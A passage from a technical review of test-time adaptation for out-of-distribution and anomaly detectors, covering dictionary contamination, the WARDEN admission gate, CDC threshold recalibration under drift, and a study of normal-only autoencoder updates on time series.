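The theory also predicts a critical share of unknown inputs, the smallest share at which at least half of the stored entries are wrong. The predicted and measured values agreed in all 96 settings, at about 1%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 1% was the lowest share tested and the dictionary was most contaminated there.

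The model also does not fully describe OODD, although Balachandran names it as an example. In the published version of OODD, whether an image enters the dictionary depends on its similarity to the fixed training bank, not on the dictionary's contents. Known images can still enter by mistake, but one mistake does not make the next more likely.

### A gate that does not read its own store

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, applies the same principle deliberately. It compares each candidate for the dictionary only with a fixed reserve of known inputs, using a frozen score. If $p$ is roughly the share of the reserve that looks at least as unusual as the candidate, the strength of the evidence is $e = 0.1\,p^{-0.9}$. To admit $k$ inputs from a batch of 64, the gate requires each to have

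$$e \ge \frac{64}{0.1\,k}.$$

Even if the whole batch qualified, each input would need an $e$ of at least 10, which corresponds to the most unusual 0.6% of the reserve. This limits the rate at which mistakes enter the dictionary, regardless of what it already contains or which unknown inputs an attacker sends.

In the experiments, at most 11.1% of the dictionary's entries were wrong. But the gate is very restrictive. With a reserve of 1,500 inputs, $e$ cannot exceed about 72, so at least nine inputs in a batch must qualify together, and an isolated fox is never added to the dictionary. The reserve must also represent current conditions. A reserve of dogs in clear weather would make many foggy dogs look like strong candidates for the "unknown" dictionary.

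WARDEN has the same AUROC as the frozen detector because it still ranks inputs by the frozen score. Its dictionary did not improve detection, and in Balachandran's tests even a clean dictionary of unknown inputs made the ranking worse. By contrast, large gains were reported for OODD, but it used different features and scoring rules. WARDEN's gate therefore prevents the damage from learning at test time but adds no benefit.

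### The error rate of a frozen detector

Leaving the detector frozen can also cause errors. Balachandran set thresholds on training data so that the detector would flag 10% of known inputs as unknown, but on test data it flagged 19.4% of them. The spread of the features differed between the training and test data, so the thresholds were already out of date when the detector went into use.

A second procedure, CDC, resets the threshold using the unlabelled stream. It estimates an upper limit on the share of unknown inputs and lowers the number of inputs it flags accordingly. For example, if at most 20% of the stream is unknown, at least 80% is known, so flagging no more than 8% of all inputs flags at most 10% of the known ones (0.08/0.80 = 0.10). CDC also leaves a margin for sampling error.

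CDC kept the false-positive rate within the limit in all 1,695 tested cases where the data had drifted, with an average of 4.2%, but it typically caught only about two thirds as many unknown inputs as an ideal threshold would. Some loss is unavoidable in the worst case, because a stream with unusual known inputs can be identical to one with a few unknown inputs. CDC's estimate of the unknown share also relies on an assumption about the drift that nobody can check without labels.

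### Learning only from normal data

Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, tested whether perfect selection would solve the problem of wrong entries. They used time series, such as sensor readings from machines. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal data, and it treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. At test time, the method updates the network to reduce its error on selected readings, so that it can follow gradual changes in normal behaviour.

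The experiment compared a frozen detector with two adapted versions. The practical version learned from readings whose error was below a fixed threshold. The "oracle" version used the benchmark's labels, which a deployed system would not have, to learn only from normal readings. Nine datasets, four optimiser configurations and five random seeds gave 180 cases. A clear gain meant an increase of more than half a point in the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the detector finds most anomalies with few false alarms.

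| Outcome compared with the frozen detector | Cases |
|---|---|
| Clear gain with both practical and oracle selection | 27 |
| Clear gain with oracle selection only | 63 |
| No clear gain with either | 90 |

Better selection would therefore have helped in 63 cases, but learning only from truly normal data gave a clear gain in just 90 of the 180. The average change with oracle selection varied widely by dataset, from a gain of 44.7 points to a loss of 8.8, and three datasets hardly changed. Nine datasets are too few to estimate reliably how often such updates would help elsewhere.

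Mao and colleagues found that the updates did reduce reconstruction error, as intended, so a failure to optimise does not explain the poor results. Suppose a normal reading has an error of 0.4 and an anomaly 0.5. An update on normal data might lower these to 0.3 and 0.25, because the network gets better at reconstructing both. The loss on normal data has improved, but the anomaly now has the lower error, so the detector would rate it as more normal than the normal reading.
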